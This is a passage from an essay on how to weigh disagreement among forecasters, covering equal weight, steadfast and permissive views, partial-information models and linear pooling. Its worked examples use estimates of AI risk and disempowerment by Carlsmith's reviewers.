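Suppose two forecasters, Dina and Emil, consider two premises: that alignment is difficult, and that people fail to contain AI systems that seek power. Dina gives each premise 80% and Emil gives each 20%. Both treat the premises as independent, so learning that one is true would not change their credence in the other. Dina's credence that both are true is therefore 80% × 80% = 64%, and Emil's is 20% × 20% = 4%.

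| | Dina | Emil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult and containment fails | 64% | 4% | 34% |
| Alignment is difficult but containment works | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Alignment is easy but containment fails | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Alignment is easy and containment works | 4% | 64% | 34% |

If both adopt the averages, they give each premise 50% (34% + 16%) and the two together 34%. If the premises were still independent, the two together would get only 50% × 50% = 25%. Learning that alignment is difficult would now raise their credence in a failure of containment from 50% to 34/50, or 68%. Neither saw any such connection before, and they have since learned only each other's credences.

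The same figures show the conflict with Bayes' rule, which implies that the order of the information should not matter. If Dina and Emil learn that alignment is difficult before they compare notes, Dina still gives a failure of containment 80% and Emil still gives it 20%, so their average is 50%. If they compare notes first and then learn that alignment is difficult, they end up at 68%.

Averaging can reverse a judgement that both peers share. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, both start out thinking that one proposition makes another less likely. After averaging, both think that the first proposition raises the probability of the second from 55% to 59%.

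In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) say that averaging almost never preserves independence, and point out that the result also depends on the order in which a person meets their peers. For example, someone at 40% who moves halfway toward each peer's credence goes to 50% and then to 70% if they meet a peer at 60% and then one at 90%. If they meet the same peers in the opposite order, they go to 65% and then to 62.5%.

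The lost independence is less strange from an outsider's point of view. Suppose Carla thinks either Dina or Emil has the right numbers but has no idea which. Learning that alignment is difficult should make her trust Dina more, because Dina expected it. By Bayes' rule, her credence that Dina has the right numbers rises from 50% to 80%, and her credence in a failure of containment becomes 80% × 80% + 20% × 20%, which is 68%. So the averages in the table are what Carla should believe. The conflict arises for someone who always averages equally, because they would still give Dina and Emil equal weight after learning that alignment is difficult.

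The choice of what to average also affects the estimate of overall risk. Averaging Dina's and Emil's totals gives 34%, while averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying gives 25%. Equal weight alone doesn't settle which method to use, since people can be peers on a combined claim without being peers on its parts. In an example that Jehle and Fitelson credit to Christensen, two people are equally good at recognising flying mammals, although one knows much less about mammals in general because the only mammals that person cares about are bats.

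Jehle and Fitelson found rules that are compatible with Bayes' rule, but these only bring each peer close to the midpoint. In their main example, a rule has to allow peers to miss the midpoint by more than six percentage points, and in some others by more than ten. A rule also can't always ensure both that the two peers end up with the same credence and that they move equally far, so conciliationists have to decide which matters more to them.

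Easwaran and colleagues think that, ideally, people should treat a peer's credence as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it. This means asking how likely the peer would have been to report that credence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Few people could do this in practice, because they would need an opinion in advance about what any peer they might meet would say. As a shortcut, Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the peers' credences in each possibility and rescaling the products to add up to 100%. For Dina and Emil, the product in each of the four rows is 2.56%, so each row ends up at 25% and the premises stay independent. The order also no longer matters, since a failure of containment gets 50% whether they share their credences before or after the news about alignment. Unlike averaging, this rule can produce a credence higher than anyone's.

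Elga's version of the equal weight view uses conditional probabilities instead of averages, but *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) argues that its result also depends on whether a person responds to the disagreement before or after taking in other evidence. Elga's rule uses only rough facts about the circumstances of the disagreement and leaves out the detailed reasoning. Elga notes that if the rule took in everything the person had learned, it would amount to ordinary updating by Bayes' rule.

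A conciliationist can accept all these objections and still say that the diner should revise. But "move halfway" doesn't work as a general rule for an argument with several premises.

### Whether forecasters of AI risk are peers

Critics of the equal weight view say that it would make people suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question, since some of their clever and well-informed friends will always disagree. Elga replies that such friends are often not peers on the question at hand. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion,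 she expects Beth to be wrong when they disagree about it. Ann may think Beth is clever and honest, but she doesn't count her as a peer on abortion, so she can hold the equal weight view without giving Beth's opinion equal weight.

Disagreements about AI risk plausibly have a similar structure. A credence in disempowerment may depend on how fast someone expects AI to improve, how well they think institutions correct their mistakes, and how far they trust abstract arguments about unprecedented events. An optimist and a pessimist may each think the other is wrong about all of these. Elga's view would call for Thorstad and Kokotajlo to split the difference on disempowerment, which would put both at about 48%, only if each counted the other as a peer on the question.

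Elga adds that the people someone counts as peers on a controversial matter tend to share that person's views. If so, the spread among one forecaster's peers could be much narrower than the spread among all ten reviewers. An optimist and a pessimist could both follow the equal weight view and remain far apart. A distribution built from everyone's answers gives each answer the same weight, which both might reject.

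An obvious objection is that Ann is assuming her own views on the connected questions are correct. She could instead treat the whole cluster as one large question and apply the independence requirement to that. Elga replies that this would set aside so much of Ann's moral and political outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. The equal weight view would then have no implications for the case, so Ann wouldn't have to suspend judgement. But this doesn't seem to justify her confidence, since it also leaves her with no independent way to rate herself above Beth.

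Feldman would say the same about starting points. People who begin from different assumptions can state them, and then each needs a reason to prefer their own. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that people with different starting points typically disagree about what the evidence is and how to weigh it, so it is unrealistic to suppose that they have shared all of it. This seems to describe many disagreements about AI, where one person may count a theoretical argument about power-seeking as strong evidence and another may hardly count it as evidence.

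Christensen is less willing than Elga to excuse people from revising their credences. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at responding to it, and Christensen thinks that the parties to philosophical disputes are fairly often peers. The case for revising also holds when the parties are only roughly equal. If two pollsters get conflicting results and one used a slightly smaller sample, the one with the larger sample should still revise substantially. Elga grants that when Ann and Beth agree about much of politics and differ only on abortion and a few closely linked questions, Ann may have to give Beth's view significant weight. On Elga's account, too, most people should defer to others much more than they do.

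Carlsmith's reviewers may be closer to this milder case. They had all read the same report, and their answers don't divide neatly into two camps. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer reached the same overall risk by nearly opposite steps. They look like peers if we compare only their totals, but each might look at the other's steps and think that the other had made two serious mistakes and reached a sensible total by luck.

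A record of successful forecasts on other subjects could let us rate people without relying on the disputed reasoning, as the diners' and meteorologists' records did. But Elga points out that Ann's view of which other abilities predict good ethical judgement is part of her ethical and political outlook. Similarly, an optimist might think that a good record on elections and economic growth is strong evidence of good judgement about AI catastrophe, while a pessimist might think it is very weak evidence. They would have to settle that before using the record to decide whether they were peers.

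## Steadfast and permissive views of disagreement

On the usual reading of the equal weight view, two peers who start at 20% and 80% should both move to 50%, whatever evidence they share. Steadfast philosophers object that this makes the evidence irrelevant. They think that if the evidence strongly supports 20%, the person who said 20% should revise their estimate much less than the person who said 80%.

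### Who read the evidence correctly

*The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) defends a strong version of the steadfast view, using the *right-reasons* argument. Kelly argues that even when two peers share all their evidence, one may have judged it better on this occasion, whereas conciliationists say that nothing distinguishes them. Similarly, two chess players of equal skill don't always draw, and the winner of one game needn't conclude that they are the better player. The peer who weighed the evidence correctly may therefore keep their view, while the other should change their mind, as the evidence already required before they met.

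Kelly also questions whether a peer's opinion is extra evidence. Insurers consider a driver's age because teenagers are, on average, more reckless. If an insurer could observe how recklessly a particular teenager drives, the teenager's age would add no information. Similarly, a peer's opinion is useful to someone who can't see the evidence behind it, but someone who has seen all of that evidence may count it twice by also counting the opinion. Kelly doesn't consider this point decisive.

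Another of Kelly's arguments applies more directly to surveys. Newcomb's Problem is a puzzle in decision theory that divides philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". If a tyrant killed every one-boxer, nobody would regard the resulting unanimity as evidence for two-boxing. Kelly then imagines a world that has exactly the same arguments as ours, but where everyone who has studied the problem happens to be a one-boxer. He very much doubts that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here, since both have the same arguments.

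If Kelly is right, it should not matter who happened to answer a survey. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a minority of respondents with extreme answers greatly lowered the headline figure. On Kelly's view, a reader should care about those respondents' reasons, but the simulation used only their numerical answers.

Kelly does see a use for actual disagreement. People tend to neglect the case for a view that nobody around them holds, and meeting someone who holds it can make them notice how good the case is. A reader who puts the probability of disempowerment at 50% could take the answers of 0.5% and 95% as a reason to reread the arguments for both, and might still be at 50% afterwards.

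### The total evidence view

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives peers' opinions more weight. In one example, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and is almost certain of the result. She shows the proof to colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. The proof is in fact sound, but Kelly thinks she should lose some confidence, because even people who have reasoned perfectly can't be certain that they have. Even the first colleague's verdict should count a little, because if it counted for nothing, so could the second's, and so on through the whole profession.

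The colleagues' verdicts are *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well somebody has judged the *first-order*, or original, evidence. Under Kelly's *total evidence view*, the reasonable credence depends on both kinds. Suppose the shared evidence supports 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. Once they learn each other's opinions, the two opinions together support about 50%, but the original evidence still supports 20%, so on this view both peers should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. Kelly gives no formula for the exact figure.

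If the evidence had supported 80% instead, the same two people could have given the same two answers, and both should have ended up between 50% and 80%. The spread is 60 points in either case, so they can't tell from it which way to move.

A narrow spread can be just as uninformative. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%. If they average their estimates, they reach 80%, and Kelly doubts that meeting alone can make 80% reasonable. Resampling their estimates would never produce a figure near 30%.

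Kelly accepts that peers' opinions can sometimes outweigh all the other evidence. As the number of peers grows, their opinions make up more of the total evidence, and with enough of them the total evidence view gives practically the same results as equal weight. This holds only if the peers reach their views independently. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Students who hold a view because their teacher holds it add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Carlsmith's ten reviewers had all read the same report, so their answers probably amount to fewer than ten independent opinions.

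The strength of the first-order evidence matters too. The mathematician's proof is about as strong as evidence can be, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have contested arguments about an unprecedented event. Kelly allows that peers' opinions can swamp evidence that is weak by comparison, so the total evidence view seems to leave less room for standing firm on disempowerment than on a theorem.

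### Oneself as an instrument

Part of the appeal of the equal weight view comes from comparing people with instruments, like the two watches in Christensen's example. Some steadfast philosophers reply that people can't see themselves as instruments. To judge a friend's reliability, a person has to compare the friend's past answers with what the person believes was the truth. When the two disagree, the friend's answer will therefore look like another mistake. These philosophers conclude that it is reasonable to trust oneself somewhat more than a peer, unless there is a specific reason for doubt.

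An obvious difficulty is that the mistake may be one's own, in which case the friend loses credit for being right. Elga's horse-race argument also counts against a general policy of trusting oneself more. Kelly agrees, but the total evidence view involves no such policy. On that view, how confident someone should be that a friend is wrong depends, in each case, on the evidence they share.

Kelly thinks that people can sometimes learn from disagreements alone that someone is not their peer. For example, a classmate may seem sensible at the first meeting of a seminar and then give weak answers to objections for the rest of the term. It can be reasonable to think less of the classmate's judgement, provided that the answers really were weak. Conciliationists who insist on grounds independent of the disagreement would have to disallow this. This matters for forecasts of AI catastrophe because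 nobody can check them against outcomes, so others have to judge forecasters in large part by the quality of their arguments.

### Mistakes about what is rational

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends the stronger conclusion that the peer who originally judged the evidence correctly should not change their view. Titelbaum starts from a premise most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it.

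Suppose that someone's evidence rationally requires a certain belief, and that misleading evidence, such as the testimony of respected colleagues, makes it rational for them to think that rationality forbids that belief. They would be irrational to keep the belief, because they think they rationally shouldn't hold it, and irrational to drop it, because rationality requires it. The two suppositions therefore can't both be true. Titelbaum extends this result to other cases and concludes that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. He restricts the claim to requirements that people can work out by reasoning alone. On his view, colleagues can't make it rational to misjudge what the facts support, even though they can mislead someone about the facts themselves.

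This conclusion is controversial. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes it, starting from the natural thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken. Titelbaum's argument shows that anyone who applies that thought to rationality itself must give up either the starting principle or the idea that the requirements of rationality are always consistent.

Titelbaum also discusses how conciliationism can undermine itself. Many of Elga's peers rejected his conciliationist view of disagreement, so by its own standard he should have become less confident in it. Elga replied that people should be conciliatory about everything except that view itself. Titelbaum argues that such exceptions don't solve the problem, because several rules that each make an exception for themselves can still undermine one another. Many of Kelly's peers rejected his early view too, which he found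 unsettling, but under that view their disagreement was no reason to give it up.

### How much room the evidence leaves

Like Christensen, Kelly assumes for most of his argument that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational response. Philosophers call this claim *uniqueness*, and Kelly thinks it is false. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a claim and the other slightly less confident, who each recognise that the other's credence is reasonable. It is hard to see why either should change their credence. Kelly suggests that defenders of the equal weight view would do best to deny that such a case is possible, which commits them to uniqueness.

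*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends the opposing view, *permissivism*, which is the view that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. In Bayesian terms, uniqueness implies that only one probability distribution is rational before any evidence comes in, and Kelly notes that even strict Bayesians usually reject this. He considers Roger White's 2005 case for uniqueness the most formidable. One of White's arguments is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits both 30% and 60%, a person at 60% seems to have no reason to choose that number over 30%.

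Two inspectors have seen the same twenty bolts from the crate, two of them faulty. The first began by treating every possible share of faulty bolts as equally likely, and now gives the next bolt a 13.6% chance of being faulty. The second gave small shares more weight from the start, and might now say 10%. According to permissivism, if both starting points are reasonable, no further fact makes one of these credences correct and the other mistaken. The gap of 3.6 points shows how much room the twenty tests leave for reasonable disagreement, but it is much smaller than the inspectors' uncertainty about the crate. The first inspector can be 95% sure only that the share of faulty bolts is between 3% and 30%.

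If uniqueness is true, the inspectors' spread would be a sign of error, because at least one of them would have responded imperfectly to the evidence. An analyst might then reasonably have a probability distribution over which credence the evidence supports. Permissivists would say that an analyst who uses the inspectors' answers this way is treating a difference in reasonable judgement as ignorance about a hidden quantity. More research could still bring the inspectors' credences closer together. If they tested 2,000 bolts and found 200 faulty, their credences would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

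Part of the dispute is about whether the same evidence can allow one person more than one rational credence, or can only allow different people to have different ones. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, report that Kelly, Schoenfield and others think earlier arguments for uniqueness show at best that the evidence allows each person only one rational credence. Dogramaci and Horowitz argue for the stronger claim that two rational people with the same evidence can't differ. If they are wrong, but each forecaster still has only one rational credence, then learning that other reasonable people have different credences would give no forecaster a reason to be unsure which to adopt.

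Permissivism probably can't account for the whole spread among Carlsmith's reviewers. Kelly's example involves only a slight difference around 70%, while the reviewers' estimates include both 0.5% and 95%. Both could be rational responses to the same arguments about disempowerment only if those arguments rule out very little. Bayesians who accept any consistent starting distribution can accept this, but many permissivists would presumably suspect that somebody had made a mistake.

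### Not knowing who made the mistake

Conciliationists answer the right-reasons argument by saying that people who disagree can't tell from the inside which of them reasoned well. Thorstad and Kokotajlo could each decide that they had judged the evidence correctly, keep their estimates of 0.5% and 95%, and believe they were following Kelly's early advice. Kelly concedes that a dogmatic person who dismisses a good argument may feel just like someone who has spotted a bad one. He answers that the two are still not equally reasonable, just as some decisions made while drunk are better than others, even though a drunk person has reason to doubt them all.

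That seems right as a verdict on the two people, but neither of them can use it to find out which one they are. Titelbaum says explicitly that he aims to evaluate states of mind, not to prescribe what people should do. A forecaster who has to settle on a number needs some guidance, and a useful place to start is the question conciliationists have long asked about how often people like the forecaster misjudge this kind of evidence.

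Permissivism has a similar limit. Schoenfield argues that it removes some of the worry people feel when they learn that their beliefs came from their schooling or community. Someone who knows they would be less alarmed about AI had they studied elsewhere could reply that both attitudes are reasonable. But this helps only if they have reason to think their own credence is reasonable. A forecaster at 30% whose peer says 35% may well think that both figures fit the evidence. If the peer says 95%, an error by one of them is more likely, and permissivism doesn't help identify who made it. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, argues that in many philosophical disputes permissivism can't deliver the promised result that both sides are rationally faultless.

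The two camps are closer than they were when Kelly first wrote. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, favours a view on which moderate conciliationist and steadfast positions converge. Feldman (2009) argued that the only true general principle about disagreement is that people should follow their evidence, and that higher-order evidence can often have a profound effect. Philosophers still dispute how much weight it should have. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* holds, against Kelly, that something close to equal weight must be correct. In 2025, *More Hope for Conciliationism* still presented the problem as a puzzle in which people who revise their opinions seem to ignore their first-order evidence, while those who keep them seem to ignore the higher-order evidence.

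## The spread as a product of differing information and priors

Most of the philosophical debate concerns peers who share their evidence, but forecasters usually know different things. Anyone who combines their forecasts has to assume something about why the forecasts differ. The forecasters might have made random errors about the same quantity, seen different evidence, or started from different assumptions. The spread means something different in each case, and its width rarely matches how uncertain a reader should be.

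### Random errors around a true value

The simplest explanation of the spread treats people's answers like repeated measurements. Each answer is the true value plus an error that is unrelated to anyone else's, and the errors average out to zero over many people. Guesses at the number of sweets in a jar roughly fit this description. The explanation should suit an analyst who reads the spread as uncertainty about a true value, since it assumes that a true value exists and that everyone is trying to estimate it.

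Even here the spread has the wrong width. It indicates how far a single answer is likely to be from the truth, but a reader who has many answers can average them, and the errors will partly cancel. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly the size of a typical error, the average of *n* answers has a typical error of

σ / √*n*

Suppose 42 people estimate the probability of a premise, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.30. The *standard error* of their average is 0.30/√42, or about 0.05. If their average is 60%, the true value is probably between 51% and 69%. With 4,200 people, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, but individual answers would be just as far apart.

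This would change the result of a simulation like the one in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Suppose people differ only through random error, and six premises each have an average estimate of 60% with a standard error of 5 points. The product of the averages is 4.7%, and the true product is probably between about 3% and 7%. Drawing individual answers would produce many products far below that range, but only because it combines several people's mistakes.

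People who read the same reports and talk to one another probably make some of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the standard error becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for the 42 people rises from 0.05 to 0.17. Adding people doesn't reduce the error they share, so a million answers would still leave a standard error of 0.16.

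To measure this loss, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining error as a correlated panel, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains. In the present example, the number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), so the 42 people are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as remarkably low. For professional forecasts of growth and inflation, *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* found that a model with equal correlations fits almost perfectly, and that five to ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of a larger panel.

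When forecasters' errors are correlated, the spread also understates the size of those errors, because it doesn't include the error they share, as in the model that Lahiri and colleagues use for economists. If each person's error has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the correlation is 0.3, the answers will have a standard deviation of only about 0.25 around their own average. At the same correlation, an analyst who sees a spread of 0.30 should infer that each person's error has a standard deviation of about 0.36 and that the standard error of the average is about 0.20.

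The spread equals the standard error only if the correlation between forecasters' errors is about one half. It is too wide if the correlation is lower and too narrow if it is higher. No one can tell which is the case from answers to a single question, because the same 42 numbers can arise with a large shared error or with none.

### Different evidence and no mistakes

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar find the random-error explanation implausible for probabilities. The explanation depends on the contested idea that an event has a true probability. It also assumes that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes.

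An alternative, the *partial information framework*, explains how forecasts can differ without anyone making a mistake. All the forecasters start from the same probability distribution, and each reports how likely the event is given the part of the available information they use. A forecast is therefore an estimate of whether the event will happen, not of a hidden probability. Each forecaster is also *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Two forecasters who have read the same articles can still differ about an election, because one may use only the economic news and the other only the polls.

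Satopää and colleagues illustrate the framework with a basket that contains a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Somebody picks one at random, and two people each see it flipped and say how likely it is to be the two-headed coin. A person who sees heads should say 2/3. Suppose both people say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best estimate given both answers is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best estimate is 4/5. Their answers are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether 2/3 or 4/5 is correct.

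Now suppose each person saw a different flip, and one flip came up tails. The person who saw tails knows that the coin is fair and says 0%, while the other says 67%. This is the widest spread possible in this game, yet a reader who knows the rules should be certain that the coin is fair. When both people say 67%, the spread is zero, but the reader still can't be certain whether the coin is fair.

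If one person knows nothing about a planned takeover and gives it a 50% chance, while another has seen the signed contract and gives it 99%, the evidence supports 99%. Picking one of their forecasts at random gives an average of 74.5%, which treats the first person's ignorance as a reason to doubt the contract. If forty people have all read the same inconclusive article and all say 50%, their forecasts have no spread, but the reader should still be as unsure as they are.

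When people agree, the right credence can also be one that nobody holds. Suppose two people start at 50%, each learns something different about a claim, and each ends up at 80%. Each piece of evidence has moved the odds from even to four to one, multiplying them by four. If the pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Easwaran and colleagues call it *synergy* when learning other people's credences moves someone outside the range of the original credences. One of their examples is two people who watch a horse race and are each 80% sure that the same horse won. In another, taken from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and learns that a colleague has independently reached 96%. The doctor should become more confident, even though the colleague is slightly less sure.

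The figure of 94% depends on where the two people started:

| Credence both people started from | Credence both reached separately | Credence given both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |

In the last row, each person has seen evidence against the claim, and the two pieces together count against it more than either does alone. Someone who knows only that both people said 80% can't tell which row applies.

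The combined probability also depends on how much of their evidence the two people share, a problem that Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied for decision makers who consult several experts. Suppose that both people started at 50%, both read a report that doubled the odds, and each also learned something separately that doubled them again. Each is at 80%, as before. Together, their evidence doubles the odds three times, to eight to one, which is a probability of 89%. It would be 80% if they had learned all the same things and 94% if they had learned nothing in common.

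Satopää and colleagues propose a more general model, in which there is a pool of many small pieces of information, some counting for an event and some against it. The event happens if the pieces in its favour outweigh the rest. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces. A forecaster who sees none says 50%. One who sees half of the pool is equally likely to give any probability between 0% and 100%, and one who sees nearly all of it will usually give a probability close to 0% or 100%.

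In this model, well-informed people may disagree more than ignorant ones. Suppose one forecaster has seen half of the pool and says 20%, and another has seen the other half and says 90%. Together they have seen all the evidence, and the second forecaster's half outweighs the first's, so the event is certain to happen. A reader who took the 70-point gap as a measure of uncertainty would miss that certainty, and would have to know how the two had divided the evidence to do better.

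### Why linear pools tend to be too wide

The same problem affects forecasts of quantities, where each person can give a whole distribution. Suppose two inspectors start out treating every share of faulty bolts in a crate as equally likely, and then each tests a separate set of twenty bolts. One finds three faulty bolts and the other finds seven, so their best estimates of the share are 18% and 36%, and each describes the remaining uncertainty with a curve. Multiplying the two curves and rescaling the result gives exactly the curve of an inspector who had tested all forty bolts and found ten faulty, with a best estimate of 26% and a standard deviation of 7 points. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a general version of this result, in which multiplying opinions about an objective chance effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

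The linear pool averages the curves instead. This gives nearly the same best estimate, 27%, but a standard deviation of 13 points. The inspectors' own curves had standard deviations of about 8 and 10 points, so either inspector who adopted the pooled curve would become less certain after learning the results of tests on twenty more bolts.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that if several different forecasts each have the right width, a linear pool that gives them all some weight will be too wide. The paper checks a forecast's width by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome falls. If the forecast is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many occasions. The outcome's percentile in the pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. Since the individual percentiles don't all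 rise and fall together, their averages cluster towards the middle, and outcomes land in the pool's tails too rarely.

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will differ from the seasonal average by the sum of two unrelated effects, wind and cloud, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 degrees. One forecaster knows the exact wind effect and the other the exact cloud effect, and each correctly assigns a standard deviation of 3 degrees to the effect they don't know. The centre of their linear pool will typically miss the temperature by about 2.1 degrees, but the pool's standard deviation will typically be about 3.7 degrees, because it includes both each forecaster's uncertainty about the effect the other knows and the distance between their forecasts.

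For yes-or-no events, a pool that is too wide gives probabilities that are too close to the middle. In the coin game with separate flips, the average is 67% when both people see heads, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 33%, but the coin is never two-headed. Many forecasters therefore *extremize* an average, moving it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, extremizing is unnecessary when everyone uses the same information. The best amount of extremizing increases with the number of forecasters, their expertise and the variety of their information, and decreases when they collaborate or the problem is hard. That would be a reason not to extremize the average of Carlsmith's reviewers much, since they had all read the same report about a very hard problem.

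Overconfidence can reverse the conclusion. If the two weather forecasters each allow only 1 degree for the effect they can't see, their individual forecasts are much too narrow, but their linear pool has a standard deviation of about 2.3 degrees, close to its typical error of 2.1 degrees. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool does well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. But the forecasters' overconfidence and the width added by pooling cancel only when they are about the same size. If the forecasters had each allowed 2 degrees, the pool would again have been too wide, with a standard deviation of 2.9 degrees.

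Whether a linear pool of opinions about AI risk is too wide therefore depends on how overconfident the forecasters are. They may well be overconfident, as Sandberg and colleagues thought the published Drake estimates were. An analyst who relies on this overconfidence has to estimate its size, which is difficult when nobody knows the outcomes.

The linear pool was right for Carla, in the earlier example, because she was choosing between Dina's and Emil's complete views and thought only one was any good. Someone who thinks Dina and Emil each know part of the truth should combine what they know, and the resulting credence may be well outside the range between theirs.

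### Different priors

Different evidence is a poor explanation for the widest gaps among Carlsmith's reviewers. Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, and Kokotajlo's 95% to odds of 19 to 1. If they had started from the same credence, whatever it was, Kokotajlo's evidence would have to favour disempowerment about 3,800 times as strongly as Thorstad's. Twelve heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one about that strongly. Both reviewers had read the same report about something that has not happened, and it's hard to think of anything only one of them could have observed that would have so large an effect.

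They more likely disagreed about what the arguments show. In Bayesian terms, this can be a difference in priors. A prior is a person's probability distribution before seeing the evidence, and it covers both how likely a claim is and how strongly each possible piece of evidence would count for it. Two people who start at 20% and read the same argument can end up far apart if one thinks such arguments are usually right and the other thinks they rarely are.

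The partial information framework assumes a *common prior*, which is a prior that people share before they receive different evidence. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), which extends the approach to estimates of quantities, acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. The framework can still account for some differences in interpretation by treating two people who focus on different parts of an article as having used different information, but not for cases where both focus on the same paragraph and give it different weights.

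In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, update by Bayes' rule, and their credences in a claim are *common knowledge*, then those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

The coin game shows how people come to agree. Suppose two people have each seen a separate flip. If one says 67% and the other says 0%, the first realises that the second saw tails, and moves to 0%. If both say 67%, each realises that the other saw heads, and both move to 80%. They don't need to describe the flips, because each can work out what the other saw from the other's credence.

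People can also agree without having combined what they know. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin in private and are asked whether the coins landed the same way up. Each says 50%, and neither has a reason to change after hearing the other's answer. Their credences are common knowledge and, as Aumann's theorem requires, equal, but they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they had seen.

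Aumann's theorem implies that differing evidence can't fully explain a disagreement that persists after discussion. If two forecasters know each other's credences, trust each other to be honest and reason well, and still disagree, they must have different priors. In practice, the disagreement may also persist because they doubt each other's reasoning or because one of them has reasoned badly.

The economist Robin Hanson went further in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) and questioned whether reasonable people can have different priors at all. Priors have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Two sisters might have the same evidence about AI, with one more pessimistic only because of the temperament she inherited. If she accepts that she could just as easily have inherited her sister's temperament, and that who inherited which has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, then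 on Hanson's account she can't consistently keep her pessimistic prior. To keep it, she would have to believe that the origin of her prior, unlike that of her sister's, was connected to how dangerous AI is.

Hanson's argument makes it harder to explain a disagreement about AI by saying that some people are just more cautious than others. It also requires people to assess their priors from a standpoint that doesn't already include those priors. A permissivist might deny that anybody has such a standpoint, and say that the pessimistic sister can acknowledge her luck and keep her prior.

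People with a common prior should also disagree very widely only some of the time. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, considered two experts with a common prior and different information. They proved that the chance of the experts' credences differing by 1 − δ or more is at most

2δ / (1 + δ)

for any δ below one half. For a gap of 90 points or more, δ is 0.1 and the chance is at most 18%.

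Their proof is long, but the mathematician Jim Pitman had already found a short argument for a slightly weaker limit of 2δ. If two experts' credences are at least 90 points apart, one must be 10% or lower and the other 90% or higher. Whether or not the event happens, one of the experts will have given the actual outcome a probability of 10% or less. A calibrated expert does this at most 10% of the time, so two calibrated experts can be that far apart at most 20% of the time.

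A raffle with eleven equally likely tickets reaches the lower limit exactly. Two experts estimate the probability that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won. One learns only whether ticket 1 has won, and the other learns only whether ticket 2 has won. If ticket 1 wins, the first expert says 100%. The second knows only that ticket 2 has lost, so ticket 1 is one of ten equally likely winners, and says 10%. The reverse happens if ticket 2 wins, so the experts are 90 points apart in two raffles out of eleven, or about 18%.

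No such limit applies to gaps of 50 points or less. If one expert knows nothing and always says 50%, while the other knows the outcome and always says 0% or 100%, they are 50 points apart every time.

If two people chosen in advance shared a prior, the chance of a gap as wide as the 94.5 points between Thorstad and Kokotajlo would be at most about 10%. But theirs were the lowest and highest of ten answers, and a larger group is more likely to contain a gap that wide. Pitman's argument, applied to ten people who might each have a bad surprise, gives a limit of 10δ, or 55% in this case. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers had different priors. Different priors are plausible because there was no evidence that could have moved one reviewer so much further than another, whereas in the raffle one expert had seen the result.

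The limits would be more useful when applied to many questions. If two forecasters were at least 90 percentage points apart on half of a long list of unrelated questions, it is very unlikely that both were calibrated and had started from a common prior.

### Using a wide spread

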